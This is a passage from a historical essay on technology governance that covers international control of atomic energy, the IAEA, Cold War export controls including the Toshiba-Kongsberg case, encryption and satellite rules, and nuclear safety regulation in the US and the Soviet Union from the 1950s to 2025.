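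The veto probably mattered less than the public quarrel over it suggested. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed letting the control body take some decisions by majority vote, and Wu thinks the United States missed a chance to find out what the offer meant. But a compromise on voting would have left the disputes over ownership and timing unresolved.

Even two sincere governments would have struggled with the timing. The United States could rebuild bombs after destroying them, especially if it kept the nuclear fuel, but the Soviet Union could not make its uranium deposits secret again. American negotiators pointed out that destroying a bomb's mechanism mattered less than controlling the fuel inside it. A fairer exchange might have put American bomb fuel into international custody in stages, as surveyors gained access to Soviet territory. The Acheson–Lilienthal report left room for such an exchange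 because it set no date for ending American bomb production.

Such a deal would still have required Stalin to stop his programme and Congress to accept early disclosures, and neither looks likely. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing only after Baruch pledged that there would be no disclosures without safeguards. The dispute over timing also outlasted the Baruch Plan. A draft directive from November 1948, in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection, instructed Soviet delegates to respond to the other side's proposal for quotas on atomic production by saying that quotas were useless without a ban on the weapons.

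### From secrecy to sharing

While the diplomats argued, Congress tried to protect the American lead by law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted information about atomic weapons, about producing bomb material and about using it for power, unless the government declassified it. The restriction applied to allies as well as rivals. Britain had contributed scientists to the American project, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 that their countries would keep collaborating fully after the war. In April 1946 Truman told the British that he took this commitment to cover only basic science. The new law then prohibited the help with production plants that Britain wanted.

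The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, less than three and a half years after the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Britain tested one in October 1952. Rosenthal and Stern, in an excerpt in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, give several reasons why secrecy failed to stop the Soviets. Soviet spies had penetrated the American project during the war, and Soviet scientists were good enough to use what the spies learned. The most valuable secret had been that a bomb was possible, and Hiroshima had revealed it. Secrecy may still have slowed other countries, but it also kept the United States from selling reactors or setting conditions on their use. Once the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear industries, an American refusal to share was less likely to keep the technology from anyone else.

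President Eisenhower proposed a different approach at the United Nations on 8 December 1953, in a speech known as Atoms for Peace. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and bomb material to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. They could do this without giving up their weapons or first agreeing on worldwide inspection. The Soviet Union objected that the spread of reactors would create more material for bombs, and it again asked for a ban on nuclear weapons. It later joined the negotiations.

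In 1954 Congress replaced the 1946 Act with a law that let private American companies own reactors under licence and let the government share nuclear technology with countries that signed an agreement for cooperation. Those countries had to promise not to use American supplies for weapons or any other military purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was established on 29 July 1957, with the United States and the Soviet Union as members. Its job was to promote civil nuclear power and apply safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to check that nuclear material is not used to make bombs.

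This was much easier to accept than the 1946 plan. Neither superpower had to disarm, so they did not have to agree on who would go first. The main obligations fell on countries that wanted reactors and would accept checks to get them. At first, safeguards covered only the plants and materials named in an agreement, often because the supplier had required safeguards as a condition of sale. States kept ownership of their enrichment plants and reactors. Barnard and colleagues had thought the chances of preventing atomic war under such an arrangement were "hopeless".

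## Export controls on machine tools, encryption and satellites, 1949–2022

In 1949, the year of the first Soviet atomic test, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep a wide range of technology from the Soviet bloc. It started work in Paris on 1 January 1950 and closed on 31 March 1994, when its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

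### How CoCom worked

CoCom had separate lists for weapons, atomic energy and dual-use industrial goods. As Wrubel explains in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989), an item could qualify for the industrial list if it was mainly used to make arms, if it contained know-how that would help make them, or if the target country lacked it and was unlikely to catch up soon. The lists were secret, but exporters could infer much of their content from the lists member governments published.

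Every member had to agree before CoCom added an item to a list. The United States usually wanted more controls than its allies did, so it kept a longer list of its own. Of the 214 categories on the US list in the late 1980s, only 124 matched CoCom's. A firm that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc could ask its government to seek an exception. The other members had 18 days to decide, or two weeks longer if needed, and a single objection blocked the sale. Governments could decide for themselves on the less sensitive items, which made up about half of the industrial list.

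CoCom was not based on a treaty. It had about a dozen permanent staff, a budget of roughly $500,000 a year and no power to punish a member. Each country's licensing officials, customs officers and police were responsible for enforcement. In 1951 Congress threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but the threat mattered less as Europe recovered. The European allies also had more trade to lose than the United States. In the early 1980s trade with the East made up 1.7 percent of American exports but between 2 and 6 percent of the total trade of the larger European countries.

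CoCom members could easily ignore its rules, as the case of Cyril Bath, an American machine-tool maker, shows. In 1976 the company asked to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because France was already selling similar presses there. France had never asked CoCom for permission, but the committee still denied Cyril Bath an exception, on the ground that France had not admitted to the sales. Cyril Bath lost the order even though it had followed the procedure and the Soviet Union already had French presses.

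The Reagan administration pressed for tighter controls. In 1985, according to the National Academies, CoCom created a group of military advisers and added robotics, chipmaking equipment and certain machine tools to its list. The Soviet Union had already bought the machine tools that would cause CoCom's worst scandal.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

A submarine's propeller makes noise when it creates bubbles and when its blades cut through the disturbed water behind the hull. Precisely curved blades are quieter. A milling machine can cut such curves more easily if it can move the tool and the metal along or around several axes at once. CoCom's rules barred the sale of machine tools with three or more axes.

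In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, which took the request to Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine had turned down a similar order in the mid-1970s. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, which summarises an inquiry that Toshiba commissioned, reports that the company then saw that a French rival, Ratier-Forest, had apparently filled it. When the Soviets came back, Toshiba Machine's president told his export manager to do whatever it took to win the business.

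The 1981 contracts covered four nine-axis machines, each two storeys high and weighing about 220 tonnes, for $17.4 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that guided them. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) also lists four five-axis machines, sold in 1983 for $10.7 million. The companies told licensing officials that the large machines had only two axes and would go to a civilian plant in Leningrad. When Soviet visitors came to see the machines, engineers demonstrated the simple functions during working hours and the rest after the staff had gone home.

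There are two accounts of how the sale came to light. Japanese officials said that the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office had demanded money for his silence and wrote to CoCom in December 1985 when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from several clues. Both may be true. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article by a CIA insider in one of the agency's journals, describes how slowly governments responded. The United States complained to Japan twice in 1986, and Japan denied everything both times, the second time relying on information from Toshiba. Norway began a serious investigation early in 1987. Japan did so only after the American press reported the story, and it admitted the violation that summer. Meanwhile, Toshiba Machine's employees had burned records in the factory furnaces. Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had illegally sold the Soviet Union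 more than 100 control systems since 1974, most of them less advanced than those in the Toshiba deal.

Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers on the Capitol grounds, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban all Toshiba products for up to five years. Lobbying then weakened the measure, as the Los Angeles Times' *Intense Lobbying Cools U.S. Anger at Toshiba* describes. The 1988 law barred imports from the two firms directly involved for three years, but barred Toshiba itself only from selling to the American government. Japan stopped Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million in sales. The two deals had brought in $28.1 million. If the lost sales would have had about the same profit margin as the deals, a penalty of that size deters a firm only if it expects at least a 28 percent chance of being caught.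 In 1981, when Japan had few inspectors and CoCom had a record of overlooking violations, a firm could reasonably have expected a much lower chance.

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quiet?

A Pentagon source told The Christian Science Monitor that the Toshiba sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years (*Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*). The United States would supposedly need to spend $25–30 billion over 15 to 20 years to make up for it, about a thousand times the price of the machines. Other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody could reliably measure the damage.

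The dates don't fit the larger claims about the Toshiba machines' effect on Soviet submarines. The Victor III, which first went to sea in 1978, was already quieter than the US Navy had expected. The much quieter Akula had been launched by mid-1984. Two of the machines were in place by December 1983, but the Wako Koeki manager said that technicians did not finish installing and testing the equipment until autumn 1984. He also said that two of the machines went to a shipyard that built only surface vessels. The naval analyst Norman Polmar thought it highly unlikely that the machines had affected the Akula. Soviet engineers had also reduced noise from engines, pumps and the flow of water around the hull, which did not require Japanese milling machines.

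Toshiba's inquiry also reported that the company's technicians had seen French milling machines when they arrived to install their own. American officials replied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, that Soviet submarines became silent only after the Toshiba sale. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Victor III, a quieter Soviet submarine that entered service before the sale.

The sale probably did help later submarines. Soviet workers could finish a quiet propeller by hand, but the work was slow, and the navy had around 300 submarines. Polmar expected the machines to let the Soviet Union make good propellers faster and more cheaply, and perhaps make them quieter. The sale was a serious breach, but it probably mainly affected how many quiet propellers Soviet yards could make. The estimate of $25–30 billion therefore includes much of the cost of a Soviet improvement that was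 already under way.

Officials had reasons to prefer the higher estimates. According to *The Toshiba Case*, many in the Defense Department used and leaked the CIA's information to argue for more spending on submarines and anti-submarine technology, while some in Congress used it to stir up anger over the trade deficit with Japan.

### Encryption as a munition

Controls on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, were harder to enforce because software can cross a border without a shipment. Until 1996 the American government kept encryption on the US Munitions List, alongside missiles and tanks, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department.

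By the early 1990s ordinary software needed encryption too, for passwords and card payments. From 1992 the government gave quick approval to mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so small differences in length matter a great deal:

| Key length | Possible keys | Fastest public search in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
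| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 3.5 hours, on about 250 workstations (1997) |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 22 hours, on a purpose-built machine and about 100,000 computers (1999) |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | None |

Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a version with 128-bit encryption in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. The 40-bit limit was meant to let American intelligence read foreign messages, but the encryption was weak enough that graduate students could break it too.

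In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a way to allow strong encryption of telephone calls while keeping the government's access to them. The chip would use an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of a code that could unlock the encryption, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that the American government could unlock, and many Americans did not want one either. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption and disable the government's access. The chip used only a 16-bit code to check the data field that provided this access, so a computer trying random fakes would find one that passed after about 65,000 tries on average. Few people bought the device, and the government gave up on it.

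The rules also raised constitutional questions about freedom of speech. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after he released it in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters later printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government in 1995. A federal judge held that source code was speech, and in May 1999 an appeals panel ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on it. The appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and no final judgment ever struck them down.

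Foreign competition was weakening American encryption controls just as much. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of them used strong methods. The controls could no longer keep strong encryption from foreign buyers, but they could still cost American firms sales.

The government relaxed its encryption controls in steps. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list and let firms export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 it persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, to control strong encryption. This effort also failed, as Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) describe in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*. In 2000 the European Union dropped its controls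 on encryption traded between its members. The United States had announced its own relaxation in September 1999, and from January 2000 firms could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

The controls probably delayed the everyday use of strong encryption by a few years, because firms disliked maintaining two versions and often shipped the weak one. What intelligence agencies learned in that time is still largely secret. The controls also led to two security flaws, FREAK and Logjam, which researchers revealed in 2015, fifteen years after the government had abandoned the export rules. Web servers and browsers had kept the old export-grade modes for compatibility, and attackers could trick modern software into using them.

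### Satellites with no American parts

While Washington was loosening its rules on encryption, it tightened those on commercial satellites. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed near its launch site. The satellite's manufacturer, Space Systems/Loral, helped review the accident and passed its findings to China without a licence. A congressional committee concluded that this and similar help from another company, Hughes, had improved the reliability of Chinese rockets and could also benefit Chinese missiles. Congress responded by ordering all satellites and their parts back onto the Munitions List from March 1999.

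The change affected far more than sales to China. Under the commercial rules of the 1980s, a foreign product could contain up to 20 percent controlled American parts and still move between Western countries without an American licence. The munitions rules had no such allowance, so a single American component could give the American government a say over where a European company sold or launched a satellite.

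Alcatel Space in France, later part of Thales Alenia Space, began to offer a satellite that it said contained no controlled American parts. A Chinese rocket launched the first, Apstar 6, in April 2005, and several more followed. Some of them did contain such parts. In 2013 the component maker Aeroflex, whose electronics had turned up in these satellites, agreed to pay $8 million over unlicensed exports, and Thales abandoned the product line.

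American manufacturers' share of the commercial satellite market fell over the same years, from 83 percent before 1999 to about 50 percent by the mid-2000s, according to a widely quoted estimate. Other estimates differ, depending on whether they count orders or revenue and whether they include satellites built for governments.

The rules' contribution to the decline is hard to measure. Foreign buyers complained about licences that arrived late or came with conditions, and Alcatel's product would have had little appeal without the American rules. But the telecommunications bust of 2001 cut demand sharply, and European manufacturers had merged into stronger competitors. The market was also tiny. If the world orders 20 large satellites in a year, losing four contracts lowers a country's share by 20 percentage points. American builders won back many orders in the late 2000s, while the munitions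 rules were still in force, which suggests that the rules were not the only cause. Small component makers may have suffered more than the big manufacturers, since a foreign company could avoid the licence by buying a similar part elsewhere.

Congress let the president relax the rules in January 2013, and during 2014 most commercial satellites and their parts returned to the Commerce Department's list. The ban on exports to China remained. The ban had come too late to undo what Chinese engineers learned from the 1996 accident, and it did not stop China from building satellites. In 2007 China launched a communications satellite it had built for Nigeria, the first it had exported. The satellite failed the following year, and China built a replacement.

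### Wassenaar

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed. Its members cut the industrial list sharply in 1991 and dissolved the committee in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996, with 33 founding members, including Russia. It now has 42 members, but China has never joined.

The new body had no named target and, as Ruohonen and Kimppa stress, no procedure for blocking another member's sale. Members agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each decides for itself which licences to grant. If one member approves a sale that another has refused in the past three years, it is supposed to report the fact afterwards. (Suppliers of nuclear technology have a separate group.)

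In 2013 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to its control lists, hoping to keep surveillance tools from repressive governments. When the United States proposed rules to carry this out in 2015, security companies protested that the broad wording could also cover the tools and research they used to find and fix security flaws.

Russia remained a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement after it invaded Ukraine, another member, in 2022. Changing the arrangement's control lists takes consensus, so any member can block an update, as Goswami points out in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*. Members have still agreed on minor revisions, but not on controls for several newer technologies, including quantum computers and some equipment for making advanced chips. The United States, Britain, Japan and several European countries wrote closely matching national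 rules instead. In 2025 the European Union added to its own list items that Wassenaar members had failed to approve. The older Wassenaar lists remain in force and form the basis of export law in many countries.

The sanctions that Western governments imposed on Russia in 2022 also bypassed Wassenaar, and foreign availability became a problem almost at once. Customs data show that monthly shipments of Chinese computer-controlled machine tools to Russia rose from about $6.5 million in February 2022 to about $68 million in July 2023. CoCom had worried that a French or Japanese firm would sell despite the controls, but in 2022 China, a large producer of machine tools, was not part of the controls at all.

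### How much delay a denial buys

A country that cannot buy a technology openly can smuggle it, find another seller or make its own. Export controls delay the country only for as long as the quickest of these takes. Suppose smuggling would take two years, finding another seller four and home production ten. The controls would then delay the country by two years. Stopping all smuggling would extend the delay to four years. To extend it to ten, the countries imposing the controls would also have to persuade the other seller to join them.

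The Soviet Union's quickest way to get machine tools for its propellers was apparently to buy them from a French company in the 1970s, and then from a Japanese company that did not want to lose out again. Encryption controls caused almost no delay for determined buyers, because the software was already abroad. Goswami uses the encryption controls of the 1990s as his example of the least effective kind, in which a government neither controls the supply nor has the cooperation of other suppliers. China waited about six years for a European satellite that it could launch on its own rocket, and by then it was close to exporting satellites itself.

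The Soviet Union remained behind in computers throughout the Cold War, which is the best evidence that denying a rival technology for a long time can work. Its Ryad mainframes, which appeared in the early 1970s, were copies of an IBM series that had gone on sale in 1965. Copying saved research but tied Soviet designers to machines that IBM was already replacing. CoCom's controls were only part of the reason for the lag. As the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* notes, the Soviet Union had chosen not to trade openly with the West, so the controls cut off a smaller flow of goods and were easier to maintain. Soviet planners were also poor at turning good research into reliable products.

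Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, judge that Cold War controls on advanced conventional technology had limited success. They find that later controls meant to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons slowed determined buyers but rarely stopped them, and encouraged them to develop their own technology. A target country is most likely to do this when it has capable engineers, a large home market and good reason to think the ban will last, all of which China had in satellites after 1999.

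A broad control can also create new suppliers in friendly countries. Alcatel could sell more satellites if Washington had no say over them, even though the company did not object to American policy towards China. As foreign manufacturers learn to do without American parts, Washington has fewer parts it can withhold later.

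## Safety rules for nuclear power, 1954–2026

Both sides in the Cold War competed to generate electricity from nuclear power. The Soviet Union was the first to supply a power grid, in June 1954, with a 5-megawatt reactor at Obninsk, south-west of Moscow. Britain opened Calder Hall in October 1956 and presented it as the first industrial-scale nuclear power station, although its main purpose was to make plutonium for British bombs. The first large American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957 with a reactor adapted from a design for an aircraft carrier.

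Governments expected civil reactors to win them customers and allies, and this was one reason for Atoms for Peace. Thomas Murray, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), warned in 1953 that countries short of energy would turn to the Soviet Union if it won the race for nuclear power. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore Sr. and Representative Chet Holifield proposed that the AEC build six pilot plants of different designs at public expense. The Eisenhower administration wanted private companies to lead, and the United States had no urgent need for the electricity because coal was cheap. The Senate passed the Gore–Holifield bill, but the House rejected it by 203 votes to 191.

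### One agency to promote and to police

Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. The commissioners paid for reactor research and helped companies obtain fuel, then decided whether the reactors those companies proposed were safe enough to build.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and the two jobs soon came into conflict. In June 1956 a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed plans for Fermi 1, an experimental reactor to be built on the shore of Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The panel told the AEC that there was not yet enough evidence that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC withheld the panel's letter and approved construction in August, on the condition that the company settle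 the safety questions before starting the reactor. Ten years later a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

In 1957 Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which gave the advisory committee a permanent legal basis and required it to publish its reports on proposed reactors. The act is better known for limiting what companies would have to pay after an accident. Private insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor. The government agreed to pay the next $500 million, and victims could claim nothing beyond that. A study for the AEC had just estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, 12.5 times the $560 million cap.

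The Atomic Energy Commission thought a catastrophic reactor accident extremely unlikely, but manufacturers and utilities would not build without a cap on their liability. Congress meant the Price-Anderson Act, which set the cap, to last ten years, but has repeatedly renewed it, most recently in 2024, when it extended the Act to the end of 2065. Reactor owners have since replaced the government as the source of compensation beyond private insurance, and the total available is now more than $16 billion.

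### Strict rules in the middle of a contest

American rules became much stricter in the 1970s, during the Cold War and while the United States was competing with European and Soviet manufacturers to export reactors. Much of the pressure came from people who lived near the plants. In Maryland, opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant feared that its warm waste water would harm Chesapeake Bay, and they sued under a new law that required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had told its licensing boards that they could ignore such effects unless somebody raised them. In July 1971 a federal appeals court held that the AEC had to weigh them itself at every stage. Licensing largely stopped for about eighteen months while the AEC rewrote its procedures.

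At hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) own scientists said they doubted that emergency systems could cool a large reactor that had lost its water. Critics argued that an agency with a stake in the industry's success could not judge such questions fairly, and in 1974 Congress split the AEC in two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and the production of nuclear weapons.

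The oil crisis of 1973 gave the government a reason to relax the rules. That November, President Nixon asked for the time needed to bring a nuclear plant into service to be cut from ten years to six, but it rose. One likely reason why rivalry did not prevent stricter regulation is that the rules did not apply to the most strategic reactors. The government made its weapons plutonium in its own reactors, which did not need an NRC licence, so a delay at a commercial plant such as Calvert Cliffs did not set the United States back in the arms race.

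On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to turn down the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The thick containment building held almost all the radioactivity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a tenth of a typical chest X-ray. A presidential commission found that the NRC was too absorbed in licensing new plants to pay enough attention to how existing ones ran. A similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant in 1977, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

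The NRC ordered changes to control rooms, training and emergency plans. The utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants because they had seen that one company's accident could ruin them all.

### The Soviet alternative

Soviet planners wanted many large reactors quickly, but their factories struggled to make enough of the huge steel vessels that enclose the core in most Western designs. The RBMK, which grew out of reactors for making plutonium, didn't need such a vessel because its fuel sat in about 1,700 separate tubes running through a stack of graphite. The first RBMK began operating near Leningrad in 1973.

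The RBMK design was dangerous because boiling in the cooling water sped up the chain reaction. Graphite slowed the neutrons, which kept the reaction going, while the water absorbed some of them. As water boiled away, less of it remained to absorb neutrons, so the reaction sped up and boiled more water. In most Western reactors, water slows the neutrons, so losing it weakens the reaction. The RBMK's control rods also had graphite sections at their lower ends. When operators inserted the rods to shut the reactor down, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core and could briefly increase the power there. The reactor had no full containment building.

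Soviet specialists had seen signs of trouble with the RBMK reactor. One near Leningrad suffered fuel damage in 1975, and tests in Lithuania in 1983 revealed the problem with the control rods. The authorities kept such information secret and did not properly warn operators at other plants. The Soviet Union did not set up a separate state committee to supervise nuclear safety until 1983. In 1992 an expert group advising the IAEA concluded that Soviet regulators had lacked the independence and resources to enforce the country's own safety rules, which the RBMK did not meet.

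On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ran one of these reactors at low power during a test, with too few control rods in the core. When they pressed the shutdown button, power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

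Soviet reactors could have been safer. Finland bought two of a different type in the early 1970s but insisted on Western-style containment and Western control systems. The Soviet exporter accepted these terms because it wanted the sale.

### What regulation cost

The best-known claim about how much strict American rules raised the cost of nuclear power comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies whether societies can turn down a profitable technology. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost 9 times as much. The case study gives increasingly strict rules as the cause, especially those that changed during construction. A later AI Impacts summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, goes further and attributes a tenfold rise in construction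 costs to safety oversight.

Regulation caused part of the increase in construction costs. If a new fire rule requires separate routes for safety cables and the concrete has already set, workers have to tear out what they have built. The delay also adds interest. If a utility spends money evenly over the construction period and borrows at 10 percent, interest adds about 30 percent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 93 percent to one that takes twelve. The longer schedule therefore raises the final bill by about half, even if the plant needs no extra steel or labour.

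The tenfold figure nevertheless overstates the effect of regulation, partly because its baseline is too low. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold a dozen or so complete plants at fixed prices to establish the market, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Other construction was also becoming more expensive. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff found in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the real cost of a kilowatt of nuclear capacity rose by 142 percent between 1971 and 1978, while the cost for coal rose by 68 percent, partly because of new pollution controls. Komanoff still thought that regulators' response to a fast-growing industry explained most of the nuclear increase.

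*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examines cost estimates for a standard American plant from 1976 to 1987. It attributes more than half the increase to "soft" factors, such as supervision of workers, which lay outside the standard reactor hardware. It also finds that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explain only part of the rise. This is good evidence about where the money went but weaker evidence about why, because a company may hire more supervisors if its site is badly run or if inspectors want a record of every weld.

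Comparing countries helps to separate these causes. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. The steep American rise was unusual. Costs rose more gently in France and fell in South Korea, where the same companies repeatedly built similar reactors. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected in a reply that the figures left out interest and that nobody had independently checked the South Korean data. South Korea's low costs also coincided with fraud, as investigators discovered in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts.

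Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, infers from such comparisons that the American increase resulted from policy choices. The inference is reasonable, but regulation was only one of those choices. France had a single state-owned utility that ordered standard designs in large batches, while dozens of American utilities ordered plants that differed from one another.

AI Impacts estimated what the United States lost through its nuclear safety rules. It started with nuclear electricity at $150 per megawatt-hour, assumed that construction made up 80 percent of this, and divided the construction part by four to match South Korean costs, which gave $60. It then cautiously assumed that better rules could make nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. If nuclear power replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours, it would save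 $16 billion a year and prevent perhaps 20,000 deaths from air pollution. Those deaths are a real harm of not building reactors, but the estimate depends on the assumption that different rules could have brought most of South Korea's advantage, including what it gained from standard designs and experienced builders.

Slower growth in demand explains much of the fall in construction. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in ten years. After 1973 growth fell to between 2 and 3 percent, and doubling would take about 28 years. Utilities had ordered far too many power stations of every kind. They eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one ordered from 1974 through 1979. Orders had therefore collapsed well before Three Mile Island, although the accident and the new rules raised the cost of the plants still under construction.

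The more recent construction of two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, shows how much management matters. The NRC had already reformed its procedures so that it could approve a design and a site before building started, and it licensed the project in 2012. The builders then began work with incomplete designs, factories delivered faulty modules, and Westinghouse, the reactor's designer, went bankrupt in 2017. The original estimate was about $14 billion. The finished plant cost about $35 billion, or roughly $15,700 per kilowatt, according to Pielke.

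Safety rules still shaped reactor design. A 2025 article in Regulation, a Cato Institute magazine, argues that protection against core melts and aircraft crashes made the newest generation of reactors larger and more complex. The factory-made modules at Vogtle were meant to offset this. France had similar trouble with its own new design at Flamanville, which took seventeen years to build under a different regulator.

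Regulation was probably a major cause of the American cost increase in the 1970s, but it doesn't explain a tenfold increase by itself. Changing the rules during construction was the most expensive way to improve safety. Slower demand better explains the cancelled orders, and poor management better explains most of the overrun at Vogtle.

Some democracies went further than strict licensing and gave up nuclear power, even as their neighbours kept building. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and the country closed its last reactors by 1990. Germany decided to close its plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan and shut the last one in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing the first half of the plants added about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits, less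 waste and a lower risk of accidents, came to about $0.2 billion. Neighbouring France continued to get about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors.

### What rivals agreed after Chernobyl

Chernobyl gave the Soviet Union a reason to cooperate. In August 1986 its scientists described the accident to foreign experts in Vienna in unusual detail, though they mostly blamed the operators and played down the reactor's design faults. A month later, governments adopted two conventions. The first requires a state to promptly tell others about an accident that could send significant radiation across a border, and the second sets out how states can request and offer help. States may choose to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, but they don't have to. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed the conventions on the first day.

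The companies that run reactors went further than their governments. In May 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, modelled on the American utilities' institute. Teams of engineers visit one another's plants and report their findings to the operator in confidence. Confidentiality makes frank criticism easier, but it also means the public cannot tell whether an operator has acted on the advice.

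The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994 and took effect in 1996. Its members must have a regulator that is effectively separate from any body promoting nuclear power. They write regular reports on their own plants and answer questions from other members at review meetings, usually every three years. The convention contains no detailed technical standards, compulsory inspections or penalties. A country that can't make an old reactor safe is supposed to close it as soon as practical, but may take its electricity needs into account. The convention largely formalized what most members already did. *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) would predict this for rules that arrive after an industry has settled.

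Foreign governments achieved more where they had leverage. Western governments offered Ukraine money to close the remaining reactors at Chernobyl, and the last one shut in December 2000. The European Union required Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria to close their riskiest Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of membership. Russia changed the fuel and control rods in its RBMKs, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, after the 1986 accident, and still operates several of them.

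After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require that new plants be able to prevent long-term contamination of the surrounding land, and to say that owners should upgrade old plants towards the same goal. The United States and Russia opposed a binding amendment, and in February 2015 the members instead adopted a declaration of the same aims with no legal force. Both countries objected because they had large fleets of old reactors and did not want foreigners to decide which upgrades they must pay for.

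### Competition as a reason to loosen the rules

American nuclear output has barely grown in the past two decades, while China's has increased by almost 800 percent from a very low base, according to Pielke. Russia became the leading exporter of reactors. The International Energy Agency counted 52 reactor construction starts between 2017 and 2024, 48 of them using Chinese or Russian designs.

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), he accuses the agency of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the "severe domestic and geopolitical costs" of doing so. He promises to free the country from "dependence on geopolitical rivals" and to secure American dominance of the world market. He also mentions the electricity that artificial intelligence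 will need. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that AI companies' claims about urgent demand have put unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators.

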